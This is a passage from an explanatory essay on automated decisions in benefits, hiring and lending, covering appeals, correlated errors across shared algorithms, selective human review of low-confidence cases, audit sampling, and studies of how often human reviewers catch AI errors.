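Suppose staff do not review the 100,000 invented cases before the decisions are issued, and all 2,000 errors go against the claimant. One in five of these claimants appeals, and 90% of those who appeal win. Of the 98,000 people whose decisions were right, 1% also appeal, and a fifth of those appeals succeed by mistake. Staff examine 1,380 files, correct 360 errors and create 196, which leaves 1,836 wrong decisions. On these figures, routine review does only slightly better, leaving 1,780 wrong decisions, and it requires staff to read all 100,000 files.

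The total does not show the 1,600 people who were wronged and never appealed. Green points out that a right to later intervention puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom have neither the knowledge nor the means to use it. Those who do appeal may not be typical. Psyche imagines an exam algorithm that favours wealthy schools. Wealthier families would be more likely to appeal, and some would win higher grades that their children had not earned, while the inflated grades already awarded would stand. Appeals could then increase the number of errors and distribute them less fairly.

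A successful appeal may also come too late. An agency can repay a deduction with interest, but it can't undo an eviction if the deduction left the claimant unable to pay rent. The agency could avoid some of this harm by suspending every deduction until the time for appeal has passed, whether or not the claimant objects. This would cause some delay in collecting real debts, and it wouldn't help someone who never opens the letter.

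A successful appeal also does not fix a faulty rule, such as the one that counted back payments as monthly income. *Psyche* therefore prefers a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits, since either can examine how the whole system performs. But an auditor still has to find out which decisions were wrong, and often the only way is to have a person carefully review a sample of the files.

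## The case against depending on one system

Critics of relying on one system think the number of decisions that depend on it matters as much as its error rate. Their concern applies both to an agency that decides every case with the same program and to a sector in which many employers or lenders buy from the same supplier.

### The same average, a different risk

Suppose again that software gets 2% of 100,000 cases a year wrong. The average of 2,000 errors does not show how much the total varies from year to year. For n cases, each with error probability p and with correlation r between the errors in any two cases, the variance of the number of errors is

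np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

If errors are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 44, so nearly every year has between 1,900 and 2,100 errors. If r is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,400. This correlation is weak, since learning that one case is wrong raises the chance that another is wrong from 2% to about 3%. It has a large effect because 100,000 cases form about five billion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

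A rare bad year could produce this correlation. Suppose the software gets 1.53% of cases wrong in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, employers change how they report pay, and the error rate rises to 6.2%. The average is still 2,000 errors a year, with about 1,530 in an ordinary year and 6,200 in the bad one. An agency with enough appeal staff to correct 2,000 errors would have about a third of the staff it needed in the bad year. If it tested the software in an ordinary year, it would also underestimate the long-run error rate.

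Defenders of shared systems reply that a uniform error needs only one correction. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow directly from one algorithm's ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting. Similarly, an agency has to correct the back-payment rule only once, rather than find fifty faulty rules written by fifty offices.

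Sharing a system can make an error quicker to repair, but somebody has to find it first. When two systems calculate different debts for the same claimant, at least one of them is wrong, and an official has a reason to investigate. When every office uses the same system, the claimant gets the same wrong answer everywhere. This may look like confirmation, so the error can take longer to find.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse choices

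Critics often compare a shared algorithm to a region planted with a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions without any such shock, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The two human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates always accept.

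Suppose there are three candidates, two strong and one weak. A human evaluator ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm ranks it first 10% of the time, second 45% and last 45%. Neither method favours one strong candidate over the other. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring a strong candidate, averaged over the cases where it hires first and where it hires second.

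| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 74% | 72% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 82% | 72.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 72.5% chance of hiring a strong candidate, compared with 74% if both had kept their evaluators. Over 200 hires, that means 145 strong candidates on average instead of 148.

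When two firms use the same hiring algorithm, the second to hire gets no fresh judgement. Once the first firm has taken the algorithm's top choice, the next name on the list is a strong candidate 55% of the time, whereas an independent evaluator would pick a strong candidate 64% of the time. But a firm doesn't know in advance whether it will hire first or second. If the other firm is using the algorithm, adopting it too raises a firm's chances of hiring a strong candidate by ten percentage points when it hires first and lowers them by nine when it hires second, so adopting it is rational. Adopting it also lowers the other firm's chances, which a self-interested firm ignores.

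Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey. Their proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though together they would do better if neither did.

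These conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms are better off sharing it.

The losses in the paper's worked examples are small. With three candidates, the firms' total benefit is about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another example, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss for any number of firms (its first author is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). When each firm chooses the method that suits it best, the candidates they hire are together worth at least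 half as much as under the best possible combination of methods. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss has no limit if rankings can violate the second assumption without limit.

The benefit of independent judgement can be much larger in a market with many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant needs only one firm to rate them above a common bar. When many firms make independent estimates, and very large errors are rare enough, a strong applicant's best rating will almost always be higher than a weak applicant's. The firms together then hire almost only the strongest applicants, even if each firm's estimates are poor.

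Hedden and Raghavan reply that combining many algorithms into a single shared one, for instance by averaging their scores, could do as well or better, though they are not sure this is feasible in practice. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so one can accept its theorem without opposing shared algorithms in general. The theorem also depends on competition for a limited pool, so it is a poor guide for a benefit agency, where one office's decision to pay a claimant does not remove her from another office's list.

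### People refused everywhere

Whether errors keep falling on the same individuals matters a great deal to the people whom software assesses. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 2% of the same 100,000 applicants, for a total of 6,000 wrong refusals. If the lenders' errors are independent, about 5,900 people receive at least one wrong refusal, but only about one person receives three. If the lenders share a system, all three wrongly refuse the same 2,000 people.

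The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rule is not usually a serious moral wrong in itself. If one employer rejects applicants for a reason unrelated to the job, they can try elsewhere. But if employers across a whole sector use the same rule, the same people are shut out everywhere. Creel and Hellman call such systems "algorithmic leviathans". Their objection does not depend on race or sex, because software could treat every group equally and still keep misjudging the same individuals.

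Hedden and Raghavan retell one such case from the writer Cathy O'Neil. Kyle Behm applied for job after job without success, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In a later, unpublished paper, Creel argues that people in this position could reasonably reject a shared system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to others. She proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening, so that an applicant just below one firm's cut-off might get through at the next.

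Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though different algorithms may leave out different people. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, since the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second.

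Peng and Garg reach the same conclusion in their model and also find that some applicants gain from a shared algorithm. An applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at every firm, so everyone who is hired gets a job at their favourite firm. With independent evaluations, more applicants end up at a firm lower on their list. The losers are strong applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates, and who would almost certainly have found a job somewhere under independent evaluations.

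A shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. When evaluations are independent, each extra application is another chance of acceptance, so students who can afford more applications gain more. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common App, a shared application service, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

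The reply that the number of places is fixed works well for jobs and college admissions, but less well where each office judges applicants against a fixed standard, as with housing benefit and usually with loans. Hedden and Raghavan agree that under fixed thresholds an applicant is more likely to succeed somewhere if firms use different algorithms, but they object that in hiring this amounts to assuming there are more jobs. In a benefit system, however, refusing one entitled claimant does not free a place for another, so a shared error can increase the number of entitled people who go without the benefit. Separate systems also have a drawback in lending, because they give a borrower who can't afford a loan more chances of finding a lender that mistakenly approves it.

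### Measuring repeated rejection

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, provide a way to measure the problem. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share that chance would produce:

H = P(every system fails the person) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants. If both wrongly refuse the same 3%, H is 3. An H of 1 means that repeated failures are no more common than expected by chance.

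An experiment with US census records and German credit contracts tested whether models that share training data are more likely to fail the same people. Some models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate samples of the same population. The models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Their average error rates were almost identical to those of the other models, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. In the census data, failures also overlapped more for individuals than for racial groups, so comparing groups could miss much of the problem.

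Tests of whether systems fail the same people more often when they share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues expected that they would, but in tests on photographs of celebrities, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared foundation model. Failures overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they retrained the whole model. The task in the photograph tests was to detect whether people were wearing earrings or necklaces, so the results are weak evidence about lending or benefits.

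According to the same paper, human decision-makers share biases as well. Hiring managers who hold the same prejudice tend to reject the same kinds of people. But bias varies between employers, and the paper cites a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Managers also differ in what they need and whom they like. The inconsistency that Kahneman and his co-authors treat as a fault in human judgement can therefore give a rejected applicant another chance. Officials in one agency follow the same manual and report to the same superiors, so their decisions are probably less independent of one another than those of managers at competing firms.

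*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a machine-learning model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then determined whether pymetrics recommended each applicant.

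On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers made the final decision, but the study counts these applications as rejected because each position attracted an average of 2,404, too many for staff to read.

Two features of the system could lead several employers to reject the same applicant. The company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers. Also, 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one employer. Applicants were rarely scored twice by the same model within 330 days, but those who were got the same score both times.

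Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected more people than others. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate of repeated rejection exceeded it for every number of applications.

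For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, which used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently, which suggests that biases shared by employers do not always cause the pattern found at pymetrics.

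This comparison has a weakness, however. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing apart from the traits they were studying. The real applicants at pymetrics may have differed much more in ability, and even independent evaluators would repeatedly reject a weak applicant. The pymetrics study shows that rejections clustered on the same people, but it didn't measure whether they could have done the jobs, so it can't show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

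A simulation showed that these applicants might have succeeded elsewhere. The researchers obtained scores for 939 applicants from 495 models and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 of them. Many of those jobs would have been in the wrong city or profession, so the researchers also ran a version limited to models that had assessed people with overlapping applications. In that version, an applicant had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

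Averages also hid differences between racial groups. US regulators may investigate a hiring procedure if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of positions, examined separately, failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

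A single employer could not have discovered the repeated rejections, because it sees only its own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that public agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms, and that they consider using vendors' records to track applicants across firms.

### Warnings about finance and government

In finance, shared models can cause harm even when each decision is sensible on its own. One fund could sell an asset without much effect on its price. If many funds use similar models and all sell the same asset, their sales push down its price, which may lead the models to recommend more selling.

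In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned of "the potential for AI-based participants to take increasingly correlated positions" (quoted in the blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, elmerdata, 2026). The committee attributed the risk to widespread use of a few models or datasets, and to firms independently designing similar models. The same post reports that in June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, said supervisors need to see more of what firms are doing to detect correlated exposures, herding and possible collusion between algorithms.

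These warnings are about what could happen and do not measure how correlated firms' positions have become. But convergence has caused trouble in finance before. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' methods of assessing credit had become alike and "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

In *AI in Government*, an opinion post without data, the blogger prue (2025) argues that leading AI models have similar designs and overlapping training data, so a flaw could affect a government's economic analysis, intelligence and infrastructure management at the same time. The post recommends that governments buy a range of systems and compare their answers on critical decisions. It cites as a precedent a US Defense Department policy from the 1960s to the 1980s, which required at least two factories to be able to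 make critical electronic components.

A second factory protects the military if the first one stops production, and a second AI supplier could likewise help an agency during an outage. Protecting against wrong answers is harder. If the leading models are as alike as prue believes, an agency could pay two suppliers and still get the same mistake from both.

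## The case for reviewing selected cases only

Software makes more errors on some cases than on others, and reviewers have limited time. Advocates of selective review therefore want people to look closely at cases where an error is likely or would do serious harm, and to let the rest go through without review. They accept that reviewers mostly confirm correct decisions in routine review, but they don't want to leave every correction to appeals.

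### Choosing the cases

The simplest method is a fixed rule that staff write in advance. The housing-benefit agency could send a caseworker every debt above £1,000 and every match in which the names on the two records differ. Arizona has such a rule, which requires a doctor to review denials based on medical necessity but not approvals. Anyone can read the rule and check whether the agency followed it. But it catches only the errors its writers foresaw. A £1,000 threshold, for example, would let through thousands of false £200 debts caused by the back-payment error.

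Many trained models produce a confidence score with each answer, so the agency can set a threshold and send every case that scores below it to human reviewers. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, traces this idea to early statistical work on when a classifier should decline to answer. The paper notes that the score need not be an accurate probability, as long as likely errors tend to get lower scores.

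In the invented example, software gets 2,000 of 100,000 cases wrong. Suppose the 10,000 cases with the lowest confidence scores contain 60% of those errors, and that reviewers still catch 60% of the errors they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions.

| | Files read | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
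| Review everything | 100,000 | 1,200 | 980 | 1,780 |
| Review the 10,000 least confident | 10,000 | 720 | 88 | 1,368 |

Selective review removes a net 632 errors, compared with only 220 for reviewing everything. Full review does worse because only 800 of the 90,000 decisions that selective review leaves out are wrong. Reviewers would correct 480 of these errors but wrongly change 892 correct decisions, adding a net 412 errors.

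The result depends heavily on how well the scores predict errors. If the scores carried no information, the 10,000 cases would contain only 200 errors, and reviewing those cases would bring a net gain of 22.

A threshold also doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do better than the software. Suppose the software is right on 70% of claims from self-employed people and caseworkers are right on 60%. Sending these claims to caseworkers would lead to more errors, however low the software's confidence. In "learning to defer", developers train a model to pass on a case only when the person is likely to do better than the software. The model can also learn that one caseworker is good with business accounts and another with pensions.

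To train such a model, developers need records of what individual reviewers decided, along with the right answers. These are scarce and expensive, so researchers built *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset with the predictions of 50 simulated analysts who differ in their accuracy, the information they rely on and their bias towards a protected group. Tests on simulated analysts can show that a method works as designed, but not how well it would predict the mistakes of real caseworkers.

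Without a limit on each person's load, a deferral model might send most of the difficult cases to the best analyst. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore gives each analyst a maximum number of cases per batch. It then seeks the assignments that minimize expected errors, weighted by type, so that rejecting a legitimate application can count more or less than accepting a fraudulent one. When every reviewer has reached the limit, an agency must still decide whether the extra cases wait, which delays people's benefits, or go through unread.

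### Checking the cases nobody reads

In the example, reviewers never see the 800 errors among the confident cases. The agency can estimate their number by having auditors examine a random sample. A sample of 1,000 from the 90,000 unread cases would contain about nine errors. If auditors found exactly nine, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 0.4% to 1.7%, or about 370 to 1,530 errors. If the number of confident errors doubled the next year, another sample of 1,000 might well not show the change clearly. Halving the width of the interval would require auditing about four times as many files.

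Those figures also depend on the auditors making no mistakes. Auditors who performed like the reviewers in the example would find about five of the nine errors and wrongly flag about ten correct decisions. The agency would then estimate an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate was 0.9%. An audit therefore needs more time per file than ordinary review, or a second auditor to examine every file that the first one flags. With only 1,000 files, an agency may be able to do this.

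The EDPS is right that sampling finds errors late, but the agency can use those errors to help people outside the sample. If five of the nine errors involve back payments, the agency can correct the rule and search its records for everyone else who received a back payment.

An agency can also choose where to sample more heavily. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide a budget of human checks among many tasks that AI performs with varying reliability. Their aim is to estimate averages, such as the typical answer to a survey question, so their method is more useful for audits than for correcting individual decisions. They build on a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The best number of checks for task q is proportional to

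√(w<sub>q</sub>A<sub>q</sub> / c<sub>q</sub>)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one check, and A is the variance in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions.

Suppose the software wrongly imposes a debt in 10% of one office's cases and 1% of another's, the two offices matter equally, and each file costs the same to audit. The standard deviations are about 0.3 and 0.1, so the first office should get three-quarters of the sample. With 1,000 files, auditing 750 from the first office and 250 from the second makes the combined variance of the two estimated error rates about a fifth lower than an equal split would.

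But the agency doesn't know these error rates before the audit. Ye and colleagues start with three human answers per task, then repeatedly choose the task where another answer seems likely to reduce error most, with an allowance for tasks they know little about. In a simulation with 100 survey questions, their method matched the accuracy of dividing answers equally among the questions, with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On 68 questions from a real survey of over 2,000 people, using AI predictions of each person's answers, it reduced the number of human answers needed by at most 4.5%.

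With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the equal split did better on the real survey, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to one of these happened to agree, the method treated the question as easy and asked fewer people, even though its estimate was still poor. An audit could go wrong in the same way if an office's first twenty files all happened to be correct. A small audit should probably divide its checks equally, or at least guarantee each office a minimum.

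Random samples measure the software's errors. To measure the reviewers' performance, the agency could mix 200 invented files with known errors into the caseworkers' queue, as airports do with fictional threats. If the caseworkers caught 120, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The agency would also need to include files it knows to be correct, because otherwise a caseworker who overturned every decision would get a perfect score.

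The planted errors must resemble the ones the software makes. If managers invent obvious mistakes, such as a monthly wage of £900,000, the test will overstate the catch rate. Staff must also remove the invented files before the system issues any letters.

A second automated check can reduce the number of files that people review. In fraud detection, an "alert model" often screens transactions or applications, and analysts examine only the ones it flags. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* tests two settings, one where the alert model wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications and one where it wrongly flags 15%. At those rates, the benefit agency's second program would send caseworkers 4,900 or 14,700 correct decisions, in addition to any errors it found. Caseworkers would never see the errors it missed, so the arrangement works only if the two programs tend to fail on different cases.

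### Giving a case to a person or to the AI

Reviewers usually see the software's answer before giving their own. An experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can make their decisions worse in the uncertain cases that selective review sends them.

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

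The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing clinical histories did. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source:

log odds of final judgement = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds of own judgement)

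Someone who combines the AI's evidence with their own correctly gives both a weight of 1, counting only what the AI adds to their own information. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement, with estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which people gave AI advice too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both relied on the same X-ray.

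Counting the AI's prediction as fresh evidence can do harm when it adds no new information. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the radiologist and the AI each put one patient's probability at 40% because of the same faint shadow. The radiologist should stay at 40%, but under the estimated weights, a radiologist who makes this mistake ends up at about 53%.

The researchers then compared the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the radiologist with the AI, weighing errors against the cost of the radiologist's time. Radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, its predictions improved the radiologists' judgements, but the AI alone did better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. The best policy therefore assigned most patients to either the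 AI alone or an unaided radiologist.

This supports selective review and suggests how to do it. An agency should send people the cases in which the software's prediction is uncertain, give them facts the software did not have and, as the EDPS also suggests, have them record their own decision before they see the software's. Hiding the software's answer may not always be best, since the researchers also found that many more patients should go to radiologists with AI if radiologists could learn to combine its predictions with their own judgment correctly.

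The experiment used past cases and an AI developed for research, whereas trials in breast screening have tested AI on current patients. Radiologists may also change how they use AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it as carefully, and the rejection rates alone don't show which.

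### Testing software together with its review rule

Two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues therefore test the software and its review rule as a single system. If a share q of cases goes through without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole is

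R = qa + (1 − q)h

In the invented example, q is 90%, a is 99.1% and h is 94.3%, so R is 98.6%.

The READY method chooses a confidence threshold using one half of the test cases, then applies it to the other half. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for R reaches the target, which is stricter than requiring the average to reach it.

The method was tested on 16 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated how confident it was. The target was 76% reliability.

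OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the cases used to set the threshold, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But meeting the target required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, which would be a difference of 9,600 files over 100,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% for guessing.

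Two other results show how a threshold can fail. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with people reviewing only 10.9% of cases, but it did not pass because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the requirement except one that sent every case to a person.

The main weakness of the study is that nobody reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, whichever cases they received. They also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still pass, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation could plant errors to test whether its own reviewers do that well. It would probably also want a much higher target, since a benefit agency could hardly defend getting 24% of its decisions wrong. But under the 90% assumption, no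 threshold in the study could have brought reliability above 90%.

### When the selection goes wrong

Critics of selective review object that software can be confidently wrong. Louise Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of public services, shows how unreliable a review threshold can be. (The paper on AI overseers has the same short title.) Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 topics. She compared eight set-ups, varying the instructions, the examples and the form of the answer. Accuracy against human coding stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer would have selected 41.0% of answers under one set-up and 0.9% under another.

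For an agency with 100,000 cases, that means reviewing anywhere from 900 to 41,000 files, so a change in the instructions could leave it with far too few reviewers or with hardly anything for them to do. The lowest figure came when the model reasoned step by step before it answered. Nearly all its scores were then close to one, including those for wrong answers. Yorke cautions that her procedure may have taken the score from a point before the final answer, so it may not reflect the model's confidence in that answer. She also did not test what reviewers would have done with the cases.

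Supporters can reply that the scores were useful in some set-ups. In the default set-up, the rule selected 36.0% of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% for all answers. An agency should therefore test its threshold before using it and again after any change to the model or its instructions. The 37 UK and EU policy documents that Yorke examined call for testing and human oversight, but they do not consistently require organisations to report how they select cases for review.

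Testing a threshold does not help with software that produces no confidence score. A data-matching program applies the back-payment rule the same way to every claimant, and its output does not mark those cases as doubtful. An agency using such a program has to rely on fixed rules, audits and separate measures of how closely two records match.

Selection can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. Yorke's sample included 60 questions about public lands. The eight set-ups gave these questions 480 labels, of which 440 differed from the human coding. She also tested a filter that kept only questions on which all eight agreed. It removed half of the public-lands questions, but at most five of the remaining 30 or so could have had the right topic, because each would have needed eight matching labels and the whole group had only 40. An agency that skipped review whenever the set-ups agreed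 would have missed about half of the 440 mismatched labels.

The usual remedy is to sample small groups more heavily. Suppose 500 of the 90,000 unread benefit cases concern seasonal workers, and 50 of those decisions are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 of all the unread cases would have a 57% chance of containing none of them. An extra sample of 100 seasonal workers' cases would contain about ten wrong decisions. This works only for groups the agency thinks to look at, so the agency also needs to watch appeals and complaints for signs of errors in other groups.

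Even with better sampling, no human would decide the unreviewed cases, and the ICO would still treat them as solely automated. Someone who thinks everyone deserves a hearing before the decision will not accept selective review, however accurate it is.

Finally, critics object that reviewers who receive only hard cases may do worse than they would on an ordinary mix, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose caseworkers review the 10,000 cases in which the system is least confident, catch only 40% of the errors and wrongly change 3% of the right decisions. They would correct 480 errors and add 264. The net gain of 216 is about the same as the 220 from reviewing everything, and they would read only a tenth as many cases. If they wrongly changed more than about 5.5% of the right decisions, they would add more errors than they corrected.

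Some cases that are hard for software are easier for people, who can telephone a claimant and ask. But reviewing only difficult files is tiring, and staff who never see an ordinary case may lose their sense of what one looks like. The agency could limit the number of files per day and mix the random audit sample, unmarked, into the same queue. It would then have to allow enough time to audit every file carefully, because the caseworkers could not tell which ones belonged to the sample.

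## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but in most experiments they miss a large share, even when the error is easy to see. The invented example assumed a catch rate of 60% and a wrongful-override rate of 1%. In two sets of experiments where both rates can be calculated, catch rates ranged from about 20% to 65%, and people often rejected far more than 1% of the system's correct answers. Many other studies report only final accuracy, which combines the two rates.

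### Catch rates and wrongful overrides

The lowest catch rates come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers had written the suggestions, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

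When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 45.5% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and inexperienced ones 19.8%. When it was right, all three groups agreed with it only about 80% of the time. With 30% of suggestions wrong, copying every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 70%. The radiologists' rates give a final accuracy of about 71% for the most experienced group, 64% for the middle group and 62% for the least experienced.

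The high rate of wrongful overrides is probably due partly to the scale, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. A caseworker who only has to confirm or cancel a debt may do better. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a computer-using agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the second, participants judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were right, using one of three displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, or a checklist of what a right answer required and what the agent had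 assumed.

In the third study, the researchers compared the full record of the agent's actions with the same record plus the checklist. Adding the checklist raised average accuracy from 73% to 77%, but the published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers whether or not they had it. The small gain came from right answers, of which people rejected two out of 24 without the checklist and none with it.

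| Reviewers | System's answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 30% | 25% | 19% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Agent users, flowchart | 67% | 39% | 8% |
| Agent users, text with links | 67% | 52% | 17% |
| Agent users, checklist | 67% | 65% | 0% |
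| Agent users, full record | 50% | 54% | 8% |
| Agent users, record and checklist | 50% | 54% | 0% |

The differences between the first three displays for agent users are uncertain, because there were few participants and each display came with different questions. But although these participants knew their job was to find errors and spent several minutes on each answer, they still accepted many wrong ones, often because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The new display in the third study also made people more confident in their judgements when they missed errors. Their confidence in these cases averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

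### Errors that people can see but don't correct

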